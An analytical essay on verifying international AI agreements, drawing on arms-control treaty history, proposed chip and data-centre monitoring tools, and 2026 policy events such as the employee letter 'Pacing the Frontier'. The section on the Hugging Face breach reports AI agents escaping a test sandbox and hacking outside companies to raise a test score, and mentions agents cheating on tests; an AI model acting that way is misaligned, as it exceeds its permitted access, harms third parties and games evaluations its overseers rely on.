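They test the idea on two pairs of treaties, each with a Republican and a Democratic president.

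| Treaty | President | Senate vote | Price at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, which the administration wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Withdrawn | Defence growth of about 4% instead of 3% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | Almost nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |

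Jimmy Carter's key senator on the SALT II treaty was Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a conservative record on defence, who asked for real growth of 4 to 5% in defence spending. Carter resisted for months before announcing about 4% on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate, thinks the Senate would have approved it in mid or late August. For New START, Barack Obama courted Jon Kyl, a Republican with a long record of opposing arms control, in at least thirty exchanges. He promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, then another $4.1 billion, but Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the promises in place and found another Republican, Bob Corker, to endorse the treaty.

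These figures come from particular bargains. Kreps and colleagues do not statistically estimate the average premium, and four cases would be too few to do so. Not all of the $85 billion was a premium, because Obama accepted that the arsenal needed some modernisation.

Kreps and colleagues' list of US agreements with Moscow since 1945 fits the theory fairly well. Republican presidents signed nine of them, and none had more than six Senate votes against it. Five that Democrats signed came to a vote, and only the treaty on outer space had fewer than 15 votes against it. Democrats still got most of their agreements through, and Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between the parties in the rate of ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is not on the list, fits the theory less well because a Republican signed it and 26 senators voted against it.

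The second pair in the table is discouraging for people who design checks, because the treaty with weaker checks won Senate approval more easily. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of an older agreement. Senator John Kerry called this a "gaping hole", but the Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen the checks and then approved the treaty without opposition. New START had a newly negotiated inspection system, which mainly gave the treaty's opponents more to examine. Good verification may still be necessary for a deal between wary rivals.

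Survey experiments support the claim about hawks. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested how Americans judge presidents who make peace with an enemy. In one test, which the researchers summarised for Good Authority, a president either made a conciliatory gesture towards China or kept to existing policy. The gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk, so hawks lost less support but still lost some. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022) argues that a hawk's gestures may also have disadvantages abroad that could offset the gain at home.

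### Which conditions recur

| Case | Companies consulted early | Procedures tried in advance | Support from trusted hawks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring, 1976–1996 | Not relevant | Yes | In Moscow, but not in the Pentagon | Became part of the test-ban treaty |
| INF Treaty | Little at stake | Not before signature | Yes, the president himself | Approved 93–5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a price | Approved 74–26 |
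| Biological protocol | Secrecy dispute unresolved | To a limited extent | No | Abandoned |
| Test-ban treaty in the Senate | Not relevant | Yes | Very little | Rejected 48–51 |

Support from a trusted hawk is the factor that comes closest to distinguishing successful efforts from failed ones. The Joint Chiefs matter because senators look to them for guidance. Kreps and colleagues consider the chiefs' backing necessary, but it is not always enough. Presidents help choose the chiefs, which may be why wary senators also want to hear from someone the president did not appoint. Outside the Senate, Obama's team recruited former Republican officials such as James Baker and Brent Scowcroft.

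Trial inspections helped win support for inspecting chemical plants, where the objections were about procedure, because companies could watch an inspection and see what it revealed. Trials did less for the test ban because its opponents also had objections that better instruments could not resolve. A hawkish American president and a Soviet leader who had become much more willing to open his country's sites helped the INF Treaty pass without years of trials.

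Consulting industry early matters where inspectors will enter private property. Only two of these five cases, the chemical and biological ones, meet that condition, and they differ in many ways besides how early industry was consulted.

Other conditions seem to depend on luck. Nobody designing an inspection system could have arranged for Gorbachev to come to power or prevented the invasion of Afghanistan.

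Governments can also withdraw their consent to inspections. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. That deal did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Kreps and colleagues expect party polarisation to make ratification politically harder and tempt presidents to use executive agreements instead. These are easier to adopt but also easier for the next president to abandon.

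### How far the lessons apply to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is one of the more hopeful studies of the analogy. It concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development on thousands of specialised chips would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has managed. These preparations include developing secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware while protecting privacy, and building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once political will appears. The advice seems sound, but the test ban was voted down even though the methods to verify it existed.

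Private ownership is a larger difference between AI and arms control, since missiles and nuclear test sites belong to governments. Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not apply to issues with many organised interests. Few interest groups lobby on arms control. On trade, companies lobby hard and brief members of Congress themselves, so a president has more people to win over and less of an information advantage. AI looks more like trade in this respect.

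The Chemical Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent, but it makes company support for an AI agreement look easier to win than it is likely to be. Chemical companies could lose the weapons business without much regret and had many other products to sell. An AI limit could restrict a frontier developer's main product. Companies will probably support such a limit only if they believe that foreign competitors face the same one, or that they will lose customers by staying outside the agreement.

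It is also unclear who could do for AI what Nunn did for arms control. He was credible because he knew the subject and had nothing to gain from missiles. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that would be inspected or hold shares in them. Independent testers and intelligence agencies could serve as credible experts instead, but only if senators come to trust them before the vote.

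Offering senators more defence spending in return for supporting arms control, as presidents usually have, may not work for AI. Carter could offer it without adding to the weapons that SALT II limited, and the Soviet Union does not seem to have objected. A senator asked to accept limits on AI might want more computing for the armed forces in return. Since the same chips can be used for permitted and forbidden projects, that could weaken the limits, and China would have good reason to object.

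AI verification may have less time to develop than earlier inspection methods did. The seismologists had twenty years, and the chemical convention came into force almost a decade after the first trial inspections. Wasil and colleagues point out that New START struggled to deal with hypersonic weapons, and the biological convention with advances in synthetic biology. AI developers change their methods faster than either of those fields, so a long trial could produce a good procedure for checking a kind of training that is no longer used. But a rushed trial would give companies and security agencies less time to learn whether a check exposes their secrets.

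There are very few cases to learn from. Kreps and colleagues list only 15 agreements between Washington and Moscow, and most of the detailed evidence concerns one legislature. Wasil and colleagues study five agreements, but governments adopted all of them, so we can learn little from them about negotiations that failed. Several nuclear deals also depended on rough parity and the knowledge that each side could destroy the other, conditions that may be missing in a contest that one side hopes to win outright.

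The research on hawks applies more clearly to the United States than to China. Goldfien argues that where leaders answer to experienced officials instead of voters, a hawkish reputation brings no special advantage, because those officials can judge a deal for themselves. An American president would need to reassure senators who cannot assess the technology, while a Chinese leader would first have to want the agreement and then satisfy a smaller, better-informed group whose discussions outsiders rarely see.

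## Building and testing the tools before a deal is on the table

Opponents of an AI agreement can say that nobody could verify it, and for many of the proposed limits on AI development that is a fair point today. If governments already had a check that worked, cost little and revealed little beyond whether a party was complying, opponents would have to argue against the agreement itself.

Harack and colleagues think verification gives politicians more deals to choose from. New ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War, and governments agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had spent decades solving the verification problem. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Verification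 tools therefore matter most where an undetected violation would be dangerous, as a violation of limits on advanced AI probably would be.

Better tools could also make narrower deals possible. In July 2026 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare for "pacing", or deliberately limiting the speed of some AI development. IFP argues that a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, so pacing could turn into a pause. With more precise tools, governments could restrict the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone, so fewer companies and ministries would have a reason to object.

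### What is ready and how long the rest would take

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and asked 18 specialists, in fields from computer hardware to international relations, to look for mistakes and gaps or to answer technical questions. Their working paper, which has not had formal peer review, describes six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
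- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Once complete, each layer could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backups. The last three layers rely on people and need relatively little preparation. A capable cheat could probably evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

Backup layers of verification help a lot if they fail independently. Three layers that each have a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5% of the time, and six would catch it 98% of the time. However, a cheater will look for the task that inspectors do worst. If every layer is poor at finding hidden data centres, excellent monitoring of the declared ones adds little.

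In their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each tool would take to design and put in place. MIRI argues that AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone. Its *Summary*, published in March 2026, restates the argument for a wider audience.

| Tool | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Almost immediate | MIRI |
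| Registry of AI chips, their owners and locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Recognising types of work from power use and network traffic | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Locating chips by timing their replies | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processor attached to each AI chip | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
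| Crash programme for a few key data centres | About 1 year | Harack and colleagues |
| Sturdier system that covers more computing | 1–3 years | Harack and colleagues |

The estimates for devices outside the chip range from months to five years, partly because they cover different devices. Harack and colleagues describe simple, narrow-purpose equipment that manufacturers could make with older technology. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is for a processor that would enforce many kinds of rules and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. New features inside the chips would take several years to matter, because operators would first have to replace much of their hardware.

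All these times depend on a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They rate a tool's feasibility as "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on technical AI verification. Developing a single medium-rated tool, before anyone starts installing it, could therefore take up to four times as many specialists as the field has now.

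Delay also makes the task harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, and a monitoring system designed for very large sites would miss it. Rules aimed only at the most capable models at any given time would be less affected, because the developers with the most computing power will probably still build those models.

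The cost is harder to estimate than the time needed. IFP puts a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a system that fills a rack at more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. For a whole facility, the closest figures it gives are estimates by RAND, a US research organisation, for a data centre secure enough to protect AI models from theft. RAND estimates that this would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. A data centre designed for verification would need other equipment, so these figures are only a rough guide. Governments would also have to accept slower computing and the loss of any secrets the checks exposed.

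### Whether inspectors can replace missing technology

Most of the tools that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research. Their most detailed example of what inspectors could do without them is to limit the flow of data between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a trained model that answers questions in text sends and receives very little. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but restrict their connection to everything else. The group could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would need access to the building and continuous monitoring.

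Inspectors can also use a short period of access to make later monitoring less intrusive. An operator would let them see the code for some harmless work while they recorded its power use and network traffic. The inspectors could then recognise the same kind of work from outside, even when the data were secret. Cameras and seals could also protect chips whose own defences against tampering are weak.

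Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about inspectors and interviews, which they consider too unreliable, and too risky for the inspected side's security, to verify an agreement on their own. They would still use both alongside technical checks because both are quick to set up. Inspections are also hard to expand. Scher and Thiergart discuss a register of data centres that draw more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 advanced chips. There are thousands or even tens of thousands of these data centres, and inspectors might have to visit many of them if developers spread training across small sites.

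Access works well for finding out where chips are and how they are connected. It works less well for finding out what a model learned in training, because inspectors must either read sensitive code and data or run tests on computers that both sides trust, and those computers are among the missing technologies. Relying on access also requires more political will than relying on good tools would. In its summary, MIRI says that early research would make verification more secure and its tradeoffs less severe, which suggests that it regards inspectors as a fallback.

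### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP) included six projects on verification technology in its 2026 plan for managing the automation of AI research. IFP generally wants measures that would be worth having even if the feared risks never appeared. For example, rival companies could use verification tools to show one another that none of them trains models on dangerous virology data.

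| Project | Objection it answers | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verification Consortium | Nobody is responsible for getting the tools ready | Government, AI companies and philanthropists |
| Hardware testbeds | Researchers have not tried the tools on real equipment | AI companies and cloud providers, mainly by lending or giving hardware |
| Prize competitions | A determined cheat would get round the checks | Philanthropists, possibly with federal money |
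| Fully verifiable data centre | The parts will not work together at an acceptable cost | Companies and non-profit partners; IFP gives no division of the bill |
| DARPA and NSF programmes | The research is too far from the market for companies to fund alone | Federal research budgets |
| Monitoring by intelligence agencies | The other side could hide a data centre | Intelligence budgets |

These are proposals, and IFP names suitable funders without saying that any of them has agreed to pay.

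The consortium would decide what it needs to verify and by when, give out grants and coordinate most of the other projects. The Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI in the plan, would lead it jointly with industry. Philanthropists could start it without the government, but IFP thinks leading companies may not work together closely unless the government is involved. The government also knows better than philanthropists which claims would need verifying under an international agreement.

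The testbeds would let researchers tamper with the tools and try to break them, which few can afford to do on current hardware. For the most ambitious prize, teams from companies or national AI institutes would each receive a small cluster of chips and a research budget. They would make mock agreements about how to use the chips, install monitoring equipment and run real AI work. The organisers would reward a team that broke its agreement without getting caught, or one that proved another team had cheated. Such a contest could give senators better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the contestants would have a reason to find the flaws.

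Simpler prizes would reward anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as how to recognise a type of AI work from power readings. The organisers would pay only for success and would not need to supply hardware, so they could start quickly. A 2010 law lets US agencies hold such competitions with private money.

A tool that wins a prize might still be too slow or expensive for a working data centre. The fully verifiable data centre would test how the parts work together, and IFP expects getting this right to take several pilot projects. US intelligence agencies and other expert teams would look for ways to evade the checks.

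DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would fund complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. IFP cites the precedent of Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban.

Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared data centres with satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. They could start without the other side's consent, and they would be especially important if governments wanted a deal before the other tools were ready. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying can reliably reveal the details of a rival's computing, so it is better for finding a site than for learning what happens there. Baker and colleagues add that third parties would have trouble checking the findings. A government that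 accused its rival of cheating might have to reveal its sources to convince anyone else.

The testbeds and smaller prizes look like the best place to start. They are relatively cheap, don't depend on a treaty, and would soon show which optimistic estimates are wrong. The verifiable data centre would be more persuasive but depends on parts that researchers have not yet perfected.

### Preparing when the political chance looks small

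Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, wrote his September 2026 essay with James McKeon, who also has experience in the nuclear field. They say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both at home and abroad, and expect the same for AI. For that reason, they urge AI researchers to do the technical preparation now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely.

Politics can move faster than engineering, which supports their advice. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 2001 attacks as shocks that led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. By contrast, Harack and colleagues note that technical work on nuclear verification had gone on for many years before negotiators used it in major agreements such as the INF Treaty.

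Suppose a serious AI incident makes two governments willing to accept checks, and their willingness lasts 18 months (an invented figure). If engineers start after the incident, a one-year crash programme would produce a system that covers only a few data centres and leave six months to settle the remaining terms. A system that takes three years to build would be ready 18 months too late. If engineers had started building that system two years before the incident, it would be ready with six months to spare.

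Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange and want researchers to assemble technical advisers. They think the AI and nuclear communities need to talk more, because even excellent technical work still has to be turned into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. More contact could also help because, as they point out, people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often confuse the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian programmes with arms control verification, in which rival states check that each is keeping a particular agreement. A device that helps a national regulator check its own companies may be useless in an arms control deal if the rival state could secretly alter it.

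An exchange could teach AI researchers this before they spend years on a tool that no negotiator could use. But it could not create the political opportunity for a deal, as the seismologists who prepared for the test ban found.

### Objections that remain after the tools work

Good tools can persuade a hesitant government, but not one that doesn't want a deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that both governments will want a deal in the next few years, and that tested tools would then raise their chance of reaching one from 20% to 60%. The overall chance of a deal would rise from 2% to 6%. That increase may well justify spending tens of millions of dollars on tools, but no tool could raise the chance above 10%, because both governments have to want a deal.

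Research on verification may also give governments an excuse to wait. Some uncertainty will always remain, so an opponent can always ask for another test, and a minister can pay for a study instead of deciding. The Reagan administration was still calling a nuclear test ban unverifiable in 1986, ten years after the international group of seismologists began work. AI makes such delay easier to defend, because training methods keep changing and last year's test may really be out of date.

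Counting chips, protecting whistleblowers and keeping a registry are feasible now, but confidential monitoring of a rival's military data centres is not ready yet. IFP also thinks that a government may already be able to enforce rules on its own companies through the threat of legal action. The immaturity of international verification is therefore not a good reason for a legislator to oppose a domestic audit law.

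Agreeing in advance on what counts as ready would make it harder to keep raising the standard. The consortium's first task, deciding what it needs to verify and by when, could produce that agreement if security agencies and sceptical senators took part. They could still change their minds, but they would have to explain why a test they had helped to design was no longer good enough.

Each side may also distrust tools that the other built. An AI chip is too complex for a buyer to inspect completely, and according to Harack and colleagues, the techniques that might reveal its whole structure would destroy it. Scher and Thiergart note that many companies contribute to each chip and that any of them could introduce a hidden weakness. China and the United States would each have good reason to worry about a monitoring processor from a supplier in the other country.

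The tests raise a similar problem. An inspecting state wants to keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, but the inspected state wants proof that the test measures what the inspector claims and does not also collect military secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that open tests, which everyone can examine, could help check the secret ones, but this is still an idea for research.

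IFP's plan could make the distrust worse. Having American intelligence agencies attack the tools would reassure Congress, but a Chinese official might suspect that the agencies hadn't disclosed the most useful flaw they found. IFP does want the two governments to discuss which technologies each would use. Foreign experts would probably also need to test the equipment or help make it.

Rivals could manufacture monitoring devices together more easily than AI chips. A device that records network traffic or power use does not need the most advanced technology, so Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could make it together in older chip factories, from designs that both can inspect. American engineers might finish a tool sooner by working alone, but Chinese engineers would still have to check for themselves that it is safe to install.

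## How incidents, insiders and voters create demand for outside checks

A verification tool can work well and still go unused because no politician has a reason to adopt it. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon tried to explain how such reasons arise by dividing policymaking into three separate streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call the problem, policy and politics streams. In the problem stream, people notice a problem and want somebody to fix it. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often before anyone in power has asked for them. In the politics stream, elections, changes of government and the public mood affect what politicians are willing to do. Occasionally all three streams come together and open a policy window, a short period in which a measure that previously had no chance can pass.

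Building tools early makes it more likely that all three conditions will coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds in one year out of four, independently of the others. All three would then coincide in one year out of 64, or one year out of 16 if engineers always had a solution ready. Real conditions are not independent, since a bad accident also changes the public mood and sends experts looking for answers, but a tool must still exist before politicians can adopt it.

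Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a summary of Kingdon's work, says policy windows can close when the crisis passes, the problem looks solved, key people leave, participants decide the effort is making no progress, or no single proposal emerges.

Kingdon thought that problems often need a push to get attention, and he called these pushes focusing events. He included crises and disasters, but also powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated a field of policy. They could also bring in interest groups, which often tried to expand the issue or contain it. Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's definition was too broad. He also urged caution about the idea that an event makes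 the real problem clear and so speeds up a policy that addresses it.

That caution seems especially warranted for AI. Anyone can photograph the damage from a flood or a chemical leak. But when an AI system breaks into a company's servers, most people have to rely on experts to explain what happened, and the experts may disagree about what would have prevented it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were apparently trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and also got into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of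 the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research system.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, ten days after the attack began.

For verification, the order of events matters more than the delay. As Nolan reported, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and went to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The public found out partly because the agents had attacked a company that was watching its systems and was willing to talk about the attack. If the agents had done damage only inside OpenAI, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to notice and report it.

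The breach added to an existing demand for outside checks, some of it from people whose support could reassure Republican politicians. In May 2026, more than 60 conservatives aligned with President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. Their letter, described in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), compared this to the certification of aircraft. Axios traces the pressure for government intervention to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. The Trump administration then began to act as a gatekeeper for new models.

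The most direct call for verification came on 3 September, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) described recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a "warning shot to us all". The five state lawmakers, from New York, Illinois and California, asked frontier developers to immediately set up a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify independently.

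The lawmakers did not name the third parties or propose a penalty for breaking the agreement. The agreement would also be voluntary, although all five had helped pass laws that bind the same companies. Bores and colleagues explained that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act, and that they did not see the framework as a replacement for state, federal or international action.

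### What the employees asked for

The best-known demand of the summer came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers were worried about AI systems that take over AI research. Companies believe they may be close to building such systems, and the signers saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they argued that society might need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

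The letter does not mention verification, but a pacing agreement would be hard to sustain without it. The signers' reason for not slowing down alone was that rivals would carry on, so each company would need evidence that the others had slowed down too. In a separate comment, Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, called for stronger domestic transparency about training and internal use of models first, and then the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

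The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the list of signatories from the website. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and Anthropic employees made up 47% of the total. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's calculation of the share of each company's workforce that had signed the letter by 28 July. Trask counted names on the website and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

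| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high, because people from other parts of Google signed but the staff count seems to cover only DeepMind, its AI laboratory. About 96% of the staff in the table had not signed. This does not show that they disagreed with the letter, since some may never have seen it or may have worried about their jobs. A much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, as thezvi points out. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

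Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. In their endorsements, neither company promised to let inspectors in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The letter therefore had support from managers as well as employees.

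The industry remained divided despite the endorsements. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that the rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had backed a different open letter days earlier, in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pacing AI development becomes harder if such models keep improving, because no single company or government controls what people do with them.

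### What the letter leaves open

The signers did not say which tools they wanted, who should build them or what they might cost. They also did not say who would decide when to slow down, or what would happen to a company that refused. The word "pace" could mean anything from a short delay before each release to a long halt in training.

This vagueness helped people with different views to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

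Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signers of "softpedaling". He compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing is small or very large, but jointly state that it could improve people's commutes. He also doubted that better security or oversight would do much once AI systems began to improve themselves. In reply, thezvi defended the ambiguity as deliberate and close to the best available trade-off between saying more and getting more signatures.

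The trade-off also affects how useful the letter is for verification. More than a thousand signatures show politicians that concern about the speed of AI is common among the people building it. But a minister could satisfy the request by funding a small research programme, and a company could endorse the letter without accepting any outside checks. In Kingdon's terms, the employees did more to publicise the problem than to supply a solution. More detailed plans existed, such as IFP's proposals for testbeds and prizes, but the signers did not choose among them.

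### Whether the signers can be trusted

As soon as the letter appeared, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that AI executives could simply slow down if they were so worried. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the same argument at greater length in September, after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was growing, so they did not need anyone's permission to slow down. He dismissed their calls for new rules as a likely attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

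The employees had already answered part of this by saying that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Sacks has a point, though, that an agreement between two companies would be simpler than a worldwide one, especially if everyone else is far behind. His argument gives the companies a reason to start before Washington does, but each would still need some form of verification to know that the other was keeping the agreement.

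The suspicion that large companies want rules that would burden smaller competitors is harder to dismiss. The Next Web calls this a charge rather than a proven motive, and the letter is too vague to test it. A duty that applied only to the largest training runs would fall mostly on the signers' own employers, while a licence for every developer would favour companies with big legal departments. An AI executive's support for limits should reassure people much as a hawk's support for a treaty does, but only if the limits would burden the executive's own company.

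People who want much more regulation than Sacks does also distrust the companies. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company to banking supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asked how companies would select the "embedded evaluators" in Amodei's plan, who are outside assessors working inside a developer. Sacks had a similar worry about METR, a group that tests AI models, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

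These critics disagree about nearly everything else but share this objection, which suggests that a check will win wider support if the company under inspection does not choose the inspector. That would not satisfy Sacks, who thinks product liability and customers already punish companies whose models misbehave, but it would remove one of his arguments.

The last common objection is that China would not slow down. The economist Christian Catalini asked why it would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* claims that a pacing agreement with China would be "unverifiable by its nature", because AI gives off no gas for satellites to detect and inspectors could not check companies across such a large authoritarian country. This overstates the difficulty, since large data centres use a lot of power and are visible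 in satellite images. But the article is right that satellite images cannot show what the chips in a building are doing, and the tools that could show this are mostly unfinished. This is also why the employees asked for research instead of an immediate agreement.

The Dossier compares a pacing agreement to the Paris climate framework, under which the United States promised to cut emissions soon and China promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. If the danger is an unequal agreement, inspections would not prevent it, because both countries could comply fully with terms that favoured one of them.

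### What voters said about AI

In a Quinnipiac University poll published around the end of September 2026, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said the question contrasted a candidate who favours guardrails and might "slow it down a bit" with one who is "more go, go, go".

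That result shows broad support for caution, but "guardrails" can mean many different things. A voter who wants independent safety tests would give the same answer as one who wants to ban advanced AI or one who trusts companies to write their own rules. To measure support for verification, a pollster would have to ask who should confirm that a developer has kept its promises, and whether people would still want an outside check if it delayed useful products or exposed American secrets. The results might depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

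AI became a campaign issue in the November midterm elections mainly through data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said AI and data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% said they were a major factor, which add up to the widely reported 56%. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

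The 56% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because voters could evidently name several major factors. CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same about the cost of living. When voters had to choose the most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Early figures from the NBC poll, published in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, show the same order, with 39% for the economy and 32% for democracy. AI was not among the six issues listed, but NBC probably did not offer it as an answer, since the six percentages add up to 100. A pre-election Marquette poll, cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, is a better indication of AI's importance to voters. Wisconsin voters strongly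 opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

By Ballotpedia and CNBC's tally, voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states and sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Another tracker counted 33 that had passed or were leading on election night, with about a dozen still to count. The results probably overstate how the whole country would vote, because these measures were held only where opponents had got them onto the ballot. Still, the polls also found majorities against local data centres, even among Republicans.

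Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and they won governorships in Texas and Georgia after campaigning partly on a moratorium on data centres. They would probably have gained seats without AI as an issue, since President Trump's approval stood at 38% and roughly six in ten voters said he was a factor in their House vote, but some analysts called the election a referendum on AI.

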